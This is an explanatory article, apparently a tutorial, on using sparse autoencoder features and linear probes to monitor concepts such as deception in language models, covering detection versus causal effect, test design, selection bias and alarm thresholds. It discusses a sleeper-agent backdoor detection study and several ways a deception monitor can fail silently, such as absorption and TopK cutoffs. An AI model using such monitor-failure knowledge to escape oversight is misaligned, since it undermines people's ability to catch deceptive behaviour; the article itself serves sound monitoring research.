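# Sparse features as concept monitors: testing detection and causal effect

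## What a sparse feature is, and what it means to use one as a monitor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of unlabeled numbers. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned from many such lists. Some dictionary entries respond to concepts people can name, such as a particular country, Chinese text, or deception. These entries are called features, and they have become a standard unit of analysis in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

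An operator can use a feature that responds to deception to monitor the model, by raising an alarm when the feature's value is high, or to suppress deception, by turning the feature down while the model runs in the hope that it will deceive less. Evidence that a feature works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. A feature can detect deception well even if turning it down has no effect.

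### Activations, the residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token. That vector is the activation, h. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace h but adds to it. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own:

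h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. What an early layer writes stays available to later layers, which may or may not read it.

Early work tried to interpret single neurons, which is roughly like reading the numbers in h one at a time. This failed because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the focus on single neurons to the neuroscientific doctrine that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system.

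A neuron can respond to several concepts for two geometric reasons. One is rotation, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with two concepts on the two axes of a plane. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The other is crowding. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that stores three concepts there must let them overlap. The superposition hypothesis holds that language models do this on a large scale, with many more concepts than dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

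### The autoencoder in equations

If concepts lie along directions, and only a few are present at any token, a dictionary of directions should be a better tool than a list of neurons. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into feature values:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a learned offset, and σ is an activation function that sets most values to zero. The plain choice, ReLU, zeroes whatever is negative. JumpReLU zeroes whatever falls below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

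ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the sum, scaled by its value fᵢ. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is what the sum leaves out.

The original form of SAE training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|, averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises active features. Designers usually fix the length of each direction dᵢ at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the features any sparser.

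That objective includes neither concepts nor the model's behaviour. People assign a concept to a feature afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. The word "feature" obscures this a little. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, but an entry's presence in an SAE dictionary doesn't show that it meets either condition. Partly for such reasons, many papers call the entry a "latent". Sharkey and colleagues note that "feature" has come to mean several things.

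A small case, built on an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse, can be worked by hand. Put three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- Japan: d₁ = (1, 0)
- deception: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- legal text: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the encoder rows equal these directions, the offsets are zero and the activation function is ReLU. If a token involves Japan at strength 2 and nothing else, then h = (2, 0). The encoder computes the products 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, giving f = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2, 0), so the error is zero. Two dimensions can represent three concepts in this way as long as each token involves only one of them.

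Now suppose Japan is present at strength 2 and deception at strength 1. The activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866), and the products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so f = (1.5, 0, 0). The Japan value has dropped by a quarter. The deception value is exactly zero although deception is present, so an alarm on that feature would not go off. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.866), half as long as the activation. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the directions cancel, h = (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish the token from one with none of the concepts.

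Real SAEs work in far more dimensions than a plane has, but they also leave a remainder. In a 2024 experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A linear function of h predicts much of the remainder, so it is not pure noise. Some concepts also lack a good feature in some SAEs. For example, SAEs trained on general web-style text tend to lack one for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. Clean features can be scarce. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), only 288 of 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on detection F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while 46% scored below 0.5,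 the level of guessing.

### Three jobs for one feature

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. When the researchers ranked the SAE's features by activation strength, a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, stood out. An engineer could use such a feature in three ways, each of which relies on a different claim about the model.

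A feature **detects** a concept, such as Chinese text, if its value is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, on the kind of text the monitor will be used on. The reason for this doesn't matter, so a feature that actually tracks something else that regularly appears with the concept also works, as long as the two keep appearing together.

**Amplification** is the claim that adding more of the decoder direction to h, which is called steering, pushes the output towards the concept and leaves the text coherent. This claim is about how later layers respond to steering, and they may respond even if the feature plays little part when the model runs without it.

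**Suppression** is a stronger claim. It requires that the model use the feature to produce the behaviour, so that removing the feature reduces the behaviour and nothing else in the model compensates. Showing that a direction steers the model well is not enough to establish this. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction may push a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other places that nobody has found.

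The plane example shows that detecting a concept and having a causal effect are separate claims. Suppose the next layer depends only on the second coordinate of h. On a token about Japan alone, the Japan feature detects perfectly, but setting it to zero moves h from (2, 0) to (0, 0). The second coordinate stays at 0, so nothing downstream changes. On the token with both Japan and deception, deception supplies the whole second coordinate, 0.866, but the deception feature is already zero. There is nothing to remove, and the part of h that drives the next layer is in the reconstruction error.

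The toy also simplifies by using the same vectors to read and to write. In most SAEs, the encoder row that computes fᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ are separate sets of learned numbers, so a monitor depends on the encoder row and steering on the decoder direction.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features in Google's Gemma 2 models can fire on one thing and do another when amplified. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and its variants. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Steering at the right strength with a layer 22 feature whose direction points towards "hair" produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair, yet none of the tokens that most activated this feature were among the words it promotes. These results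 show that the text a feature fires on is a poor guide to what steering with it does. They are not quite a test of detection, because the researchers compared tokens with tokens and did not use labelled examples of a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of current practice in general, arguing that activating examples and automatic descriptions identify what a feature appears to represent but leave open how changing it affects the rest of the model.

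### Linear probes, the supervised alternative

An engineer who already knows which concept to watch for can train a linear probe instead of searching a dictionary of SAE features. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations h and learns weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high on examples with the concept and low on examples without it. A single SAE feature similarly takes a weighted sum of h and adds an offset. But the SAE learns its weights by reconstructing the model's activations on unlabelled text, while the probe learns them from labelled examples of one concept chosen in advance.

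Probes make good detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that places it in the year 2024. The detector was the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. In one example, the prompts asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. Although the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the detector picked out triggered inputs with an AUC above 99%, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. This makes detection easier, but deleting the detector's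 direction may not stop the harmful behaviour, because nothing identifies it as the direction the model acts on.

### How "decodable" came apart from "used"

The distinction is older than SAEs. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes for a range of linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentence structure, and many took a high score as a sign that the model relied on the property. The models they studied were tiny by today's standards, but the controls that came out of this work are still in use.

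In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's good score reflected the model or only the probe. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then compared probes on these labels and on a real task, tagging parts of speech, using activations from a model called ELMo. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one. The nearly identical scores on the real task were therefore not equally good evidence about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar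 control, reporting each probe's AUC minus that of a control probe trained on altered labels.

Selectivity still concerns only what a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how a model behaves without the property. They trained a linear probe for the property on the activations of BERT, an early language model, and deleted the direction it found. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

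| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | Property deleted (%) | Random directions deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while a random deletion of the same size lowered it by fewer than 5. In the dependency row, accuracy fell to 7%, but this is not strong evidence that the model uses dependency information, because the procedure removed 738 directions and a random deletion of that size did nearly as much damage.

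Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion across the six properties they studied. Six is a small sample for testing a correlation, so the individual results are stronger evidence. The null result for phrase starts also depends on the set-up. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, deleting phrase starts had a small effect, lowering the score by 0.8 points compared with 0.25 for random directions. Even an unchanged score does not prove that a model ignores a property, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another route through the network may preserve the behaviour.

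Sometimes, though, a model does use what a probe finds. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the literature, Belinkov (2021) also describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that test agreement. Belinkov concluded that probing can establish how extractable a property is, but only an intervention can reveal whether the model uses it.

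SAE features have the same problem, even though they are not trained on labels. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. A claim near the bottom is that some decoder can read a concept's value from the activation, which is roughly what an alarm requires. A claim near the top is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway in question, which is what suppression requires. They add that one level does not imply the next, so no amount of evidence for detection establishes that the model uses the feature.

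## Choosing a feature and building the labelled test

A detection score depends on the examples as much as on the feature. An evaluator who chooses negatives carelessly, or who uses the same texts to pick a feature and to score it, can get a high AUC from a feature unrelated to the concept. Evaluators guard against this mostly through work they do before computing any score.

### Writing the concept down

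"Deception" is too vague to label. If an operator wants to catch an assistant misleading its user, one workable definition is that the assistant asserts something to the user that it treated as false in its earlier reasoning. Under this definition, an honest mistake is a negative. So is an essay about a famous swindler, although it is full of words about lying, and so is a story the user asked for in which a villain lies. The definition doesn't settle other cases, such as a true but misleading answer, or silence about a fact the user needed. The evaluator should decide how to label these before looking at any feature's values, because afterwards it is tempting to choose labels that favour the feature.

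It helps to have two people label the examples independently and to score the examples they disagree on separately, as a boundary set. Dropping these examples would make the test easier than monitoring in practice.

The label usually covers a whole text, whereas a feature has a value on every token, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining these values into one score. Taking the maximum suits a single lie in a long reply, but it makes the score depend on length. For example, a useless feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in 9.5% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. If all the positives have 1,000 tokens and all the negatives have 100, its AUC is 0.77.

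### Matching positives and negatives

Length, topic, format and vocabulary are nuisance variables here, meaning they differ between positives and negatives but aren't part of the concept. If the deceptive examples come from role-play about money and the honest ones from an encyclopedia, a finance feature will appear to detect deception.

The remedy is to pair each positive example with a negative one that has the same topic and format, about the same length and mostly the same words. For deception, one could take a question and a piece of reasoning and write two replies, one that reports the reasoning faithfully and one that contradicts it. A simple way to check the matching is to train a classifier on only the nuisance variables, such as length and word counts. If it separates the two groups with an AUC well above 0.5, the matching has failed.

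Work on chess models shows how much an unmatched test can inflate scores. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned chess from move transcripts, then tried to rebuild the board from the features. At the first layer the rebuilt boards scored 0.52, although linear probes found little board information there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so a feature could score well without tracking the game. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on a randomly initialised model also scored 0.89 on castling rights, which correlate with the move number. Such shortcuts are easier to find in chess, where the true board is known, than in ordinary language, where the evaluator has to guess what they might be.

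### Separate data for selecting and for testing

Even perfectly matched examples give an inflated score if the evaluator uses them both to pick a feature and to report how good it is. The size of the inflation follows from a short calculation. With n positives and n negatives, a feature unrelated to the concept has an AUC that varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

For n = 50, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a single useless feature would rarely score above 0.62. But an SAE may have 16,000 features, and the highest of 16,000 independent draws is almost four standard deviations above the average.

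| Positives and negatives (each) | Standard deviation of a useless feature's AUC | Expected AUC of the best of 16,000 useless features | Expected AUC of that feature on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The calculation treats the features as independent and ignores ties. Real features overlap and are inactive on most text, which makes the inflation somewhat smaller, but it can still change which feature scores highest. With 50 examples of each kind, a feature with a true AUC of 0.75 would score below the useless feature that did best by chance about a third of the time.

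The evaluator should therefore rank all 16,000 features on one set, test a few finalists on a second set, and report only the score from the second. Choosing the best of several finalists still inflates that score somewhat. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the best of five useless features will score about 0.53 on average, which is tolerable. The two sets also need different source material, because a test set that paraphrases scenarios from the selection set partly repeats the selection.

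### Four ways to find candidates

Most people start with **automatic text labels**. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read up to 15 texts on which a feature is most active and write a short description. A second model receives the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not, and predicts which ones activate the feature; its accuracy is the label's score.

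Searching the descriptions for "deception" is quick and needs no labelled data, but the scoring test starts from texts that activate the feature, not from texts that contain the concept. A feature that fires on one deceptive text in twenty, and on nothing else, could therefore have an accurate label and a high score. Random negatives are also easy to reject because they will include few honest texts about lying, which are needed to identify a feature that responds to the vocabulary of deception rather than to deception itself.

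With labelled examples, an evaluator can instead rank features by the **difference in mean activation** between positives and negatives. This ranking can place a feature that activates strongly on a few positives above one that activates weakly on most of them. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 on 10% of the positives and zero everywhere else, while feature B has an activation of 0.8 on 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, and zero elsewhere. The difference in means is 1.0 for A and 0.68 for B, so A ranks first. But A has an AUC of only 0.55, against 0.925 for B, because A is zero on 90% of the positives.

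**Correlation** with the label doesn't depend on the scale of a feature's activations. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it is 0.23 for A and 0.85 for B, which ranks them correctly. It is still sensitive to outliers and to the proportion of positives. Both methods also score one feature at a time, so they can fill a shortlist with near-copies of the same feature and miss a weaker one that detects the remaining cases.

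A **k-sparse probe** is a linear probe restricted to k features, with k often between 1 and 10. The evaluator picks the features and fits their weights on the selection set, then scores the probe on the test set. Comparing k = 1 with k = 5 shows whether one feature captures the concept or it is spread over several. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over a range of concepts rose from 0.72 with one feature to 0.85 with five. Evaluators usually choose the k features by their individual differences in means, so they can miss features that are informative only in combination. A good five-feature probe is also less convenient for suppression, because the evaluator has to turn down five features and check the side effects of each.

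All four methods look for features that respond to the concept. They will miss a feature that responds weakly to the concept but strongly affects the behaviour, so finding a feature to suppress also requires ranking features by their effect on it.

### Association, selectivity and causal relevance

An unusually complete version of this procedure comes from particle physics. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. Its input is a sequence of light pulses from IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model's final summary of each event. They divided a million simulated events into five sets with no overlap:

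| Purpose | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | 75% |
| Checking its reconstruction and choosing its settings | 10% |
| Finding candidate features | 7% |
| Validating the candidates | 6% |
| Testing interventions | 2% |

The concepts had numerical definitions. IceCube marks a pulse as auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor confirmed it. Unconfirmed pulses are more likely to be noise. In a clean event, less than 5% of the pulses were auxiliary, and these carried less than 5% of the total charge. A bright event had a total charge of at least 160 units.

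The researchers first measured association, ranking features on the discovery set and scoring them again on the validation set. They used AUC, the difference in means, how often the feature fired, and how over-represented the concept was among the feature's highest values. The leading candidate had an AUC of 0.91 for separating bright, clean events from dim events dominated by auxiliary pulses.

The second step tested **selectivity**. The researchers matched positives and negatives jointly on five nuisance variables (the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction) and recomputed the AUC. They also compared each candidate with other features that fired about as often. The leading candidate's AUC fell to 0.79, still enough to pass. Some of that fall was to be expected, because total charge was also part of the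 definition of "bright", so matching on it removed part of the concept itself. In a further test within clean events, the feature also separated bright events from dim ones, with an AUC of 0.82, so the researchers called it a "bright-clean" feature instead of a measure of event quality. Most of the weaker candidates failed that test.

The researchers tested **causal relevance** last, and only for features that had passed the other two steps. They set a feature to zero, or overwrote it with a value from the opposite class, and compared the effect with that of the same operation on control features that fired at a similar rate. Zeroing the bright-clean feature changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, against 0.024 for the controls. The part of the model that predicts direction barely used this feature, although it had passed every detection test. By contrast, zeroing a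 feature that had failed the selectivity test raised the error on clean events by 11 to 15 degrees.

They also repeated the search on four SAEs trained from different random starting points. A counterpart of the bright-clean feature appeared in all four and met the full criteria in three. A feature for auxiliary activity met them in only one. An evaluator who has tested a single SAE can't tell whether a feature would meet the criteria in most such SAEs or only a few.

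The physics case is easier than deception for two reasons. The simulation supplies the true direction of every neutrino, so the researchers could match on it exactly. Their main contrast also excluded intermediate cases, such as an event with 40% auxiliary pulses, which a deployed monitor would have to handle.

### Why a well-labelled feature can stay silent

A feature can have an accurate label, fire on no negatives, and still miss many positives. One cause is **splitting**. A larger dictionary may have separate features for scams, bluffing and false identities instead of a single feature for deception. If each covers a different third of the positives and never fires on a negative, each alone has an AUC of 0.67, but the maximum of their three activations has an AUC of 1. A k-sparse probe can find such a group, but a search for the single best feature can't.

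**Absorption** is harder to notice. Suppose every fraud is a deception and fraud is common enough to have its own feature. On a deceptive token the model writes a unit direction g. On a fraudulent token it also writes a perpendicular unit direction s, so that h = g + s. An SAE could use g and s as its two decoder directions. Both features would then have the value 1 on fraud, giving a sum of 2, and training penalises the sum of feature values. The fraud feature could instead point along (g + s)/√2 and be the only active feature, with the value √2. The reconstruction is just as exact and the sum falls to 1.41, so training favours this option. The deception feature is then zero on fraud, because the fraud feature already includes the deception direction.

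The result is a feature for "deception, except fraud". The texts that activate it most are all deceptive, so its label looks right. If a tenth of the positives in the test set are frauds, its AUC could still be 0.95, and an evaluator could easily mistake the missed frauds for noise. If 60% of the deception in real traffic is fraud, the alarm misses that 60%. The concept definition should therefore list the known subtypes, and the evaluator should report how often the feature fires on each. Larger dictionaries tend to make absorption worse. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and text-label scores for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

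The third cause is a **fixed limit on active features**. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features active, so a feature can drop to zero because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when a text is reworded. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and analysed rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) separately.

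| Active features allowed (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a very small gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 0.57 and 0.59. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so tuning the SAE on reconstruction alone would have led towards the less stable setting. Common features were much steadier, with sensitivity falling only from 0.998 to 0.956 when dictionary size and k rose together.

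Huang and colleagues traced the loss to features crowded around the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the features just above the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. One feature held the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022, then fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning.

These figures do not show that a small k makes a better monitor. Sensitivity counts only features that were active on the original text, and a larger k activates weak features that a smaller k would have left inactive on both the original and the paraphrase. The measurements also used one averaged vector per text, whereas a monitor usually reads individual tokens. The study had no labelled concepts, so some of the lost features may have tracked wording that the paraphrase changed. Sensitivity fell less in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 0.987 to 0.929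 when dictionary size and k both quadrupled.

The researchers then added a training penalty that keeps a feature ranked above its closest rivals after a paraphrase. It raised the sensitivity of rare features by 12.3 points on the pairs they had used to choose among 16 settings, and by 8.8 points on fresh pairs. Some of the difference may be selection bias of the kind calculated above, although the fresh pairs were also harder for the unmodified SAE. The penalty did not help in Gemma-2-9B.

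A simpler option is for the monitor to read the feature's score before the cutoff. The encoder computes that score whether or not the feature makes the top k. This would not undo absorption, because in absorption the encoder has learned to give the general feature a low score on the special case.

### The random-dictionary control

Testing on held-out data filters out features that scored well by luck on one sample, but not those with a real, accidental correlation with the concept. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will partly align with the concept's direction by chance, and they will still do so on new text. To measure how much of a score comes from the size of the dictionary, an evaluator can run the same search on a dictionary with random components.

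Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines, each with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed while everything else trained. The second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The third had fixed random encoder directions. The table gives the results for one SAE design. The editing score comes from a test that swaps feature values between tokens so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

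| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one feature | Probe accuracy, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.5. With one feature, the frozen decoder came within three points of the trained SAE. The text labels' scores were also close, averaging 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

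That conclusion holds for single-feature probes and text labels, but the abstract goes too far in saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The frozen decoder nearly tied on one-feature probing but fell far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder, which tied on editing, was 13 points behind on five-feature probing. It is also less random than it sounds, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with another, learned direction. Across all the models and layers tested, with three training runs per version, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

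The same paper includes a test with known answers. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Real concepts are correlated in ways the artificial directions were not, so the percentages may not carry over, but the pattern suggests that a ready-made feature for a rare behaviour may be hard to find.

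Other researchers have randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models got text-label scores similar to those from trained ones. But on the stricter test in the chess work, SAE features from the trained model rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for features from a random model. The results probably differ because a text label can describe any regularity in what activates a feature, whereas the board test requires particular facts about the board.

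Replies to Korznikov and colleagues have so far qualified the result more than disputed it. Shi and colleagues point out that the frozen baselines still contain trained parts. They also note that the editing scores of trained and frozen SAEs cluster near 0.5 at the other two sites tested, so only layer 12 is informative on editing. Finally, they cite a test by Makelov and colleagues of whether changing a few features could control which name GPT-2 used to complete a sentence. An SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse on this test than trained ones.

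Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that whether trained SAE features have more effect than random ones can depend on how the effect is reported. He compared the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's features with features from a random dictionary that fired equally often, removing one feature at a time. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones when measured by the raw change in the model's output, but 1.69 times the effect when that change was divided by the size of the change made to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant.

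For a single concept, the control is to run the whole search twice, once on the real SAE and once on a random dictionary of the same size, with the same selection and test sets. Suppose the best real feature has a test AUC of 0.80 and the best random one has 0.78. The real feature might still work as a monitor, but its score would be almost no evidence that the SAE had isolated deception.

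## Measuring how well a feature detects a concept

The evaluator measures detection by running the candidate feature on an untouched test set. Most papers summarise the result in one number, AUC. AUC is useful for comparing features, but if an operator chooses a monitor by AUC alone, 98% of its alarms can be false.

### AUC as a ranking probability

Because AUC is a ranking probability, an evaluator can work it out on a small test set by comparing every positive with every negative and counting ties as half. Suppose a deception feature gives these scores:

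- deceptive replies: 3.1, 1.4, 0.6, 0
- honest replies: 0.9, 0, 0, 0

Four deceptive replies and four honest replies make 16 pairs. The deceptive replies with scores of 3.1 and 1.4 each rank above all four honest replies, which gives 8 points. The deceptive reply with a score of 0.6 ranks above three of them, which gives 3 points. The deceptive reply with a score of 0 ranks below the honest reply with a score of 0.9 and ties with the other three, which gives 1.5 points. The total is 12.5 out of 16, so the AUC is 0.78.

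A working monitor also needs a threshold:

| Alarm if the score is at least | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is an operating point. Recall is the share of deceptive replies that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies that do. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold, and AUC is the area under it.

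SAE features are exactly zero on many inputs, which limits the choice of threshold. Here one deceptive reply and three honest ones all score zero, so any threshold that flags the deceptive reply flags every reply. The AUC still includes half credit for each of these three ties, which adds 0.09 in total.

### From token values to one score per text

Each reply in that example already had a single score, but the choice of rule for combining token values into a score can reverse how two replies rank. Suppose a deceptive reply and an honest one each have 200 tokens. In the deceptive reply, the feature has the value 8 on the one token where the lie occurs and zero elsewhere. In the honest reply, which mentions a fraud case halfway through, it has the value 0.5 on 20 tokens.

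| Rule | Deceptive reply | Honest reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 0.5 | Deceptive |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.05 | Honest |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | Tie |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules that fall between taking the mean of the token scores and taking the maximum. One averages the scores within a sliding window and keeps the highest average, so a run of high scores counts for more than an isolated spike. Another takes a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens, with a temperature that moves it between the plain mean and the maximum. An attention probe learns from labelled data how to weight the tokens.

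The best rule for pooling over tokens depends on the task. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a probe's AUC, averaged over 20 domains, was 0.952 when it read the last token, 0.885 with the maximum and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens. Taking the mean over only the response raised it to 0.932, so much of the loss came from including the prompt. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum also did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. But the directions were fitted at the last token, so the result shows that such directions transfer badly to other tokens. Directions fitted on all tokens might have done better.

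The ranking was different for security flaws in code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) used cross-validation to choose among four rules for each of five models. Cross-validation selected the maximum for four models and a sliding-window maximum for the fifth. A plausible reason is that a flaw sits in a few lines, whereas a model's overall judgement of a conversation may be concentrated at the end.

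All these studies used probes with their own learned weights. A single SAE feature has no weights to refit, so if it fires only on the deceptive words, reading only the last token will miss it. The rule for reading activations across tokens should be chosen on the selection set, as the feature is.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

AUC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 requests, of which 100 contain the concept. At one threshold it has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, so it finds 90 of the 100 positives and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%.

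A stricter threshold gives 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The monitor now finds 60 positives and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is about 38%. It misses 30 more positives, but reviewers have about 160 alarms to read instead of 5,085.

In general, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set that is half positive, the looser threshold would have a precision of 95%. The monitor is the same in both cases, so precision on a balanced test set does not predict precision in use.

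Two monitors with the same AUC can have very different recall at the strict thresholds that rare concepts require. Suppose a sparse feature fires on 60% of positives and 0.1% of negatives, always at the same value, and is zero otherwise. Its AUC is 0.80. A second monitor has the same AUC, but its scores are normally distributed in both groups, with the positives shifted up by 1.19 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the sparse feature detects 60% of positives and the second monitor detects 3%. To reach 90% recall, the sparse feature would have to flag everything, while the second monitor would flag 54% of negatives.

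### Precision-recall curves and recall at a fixed false positive rate

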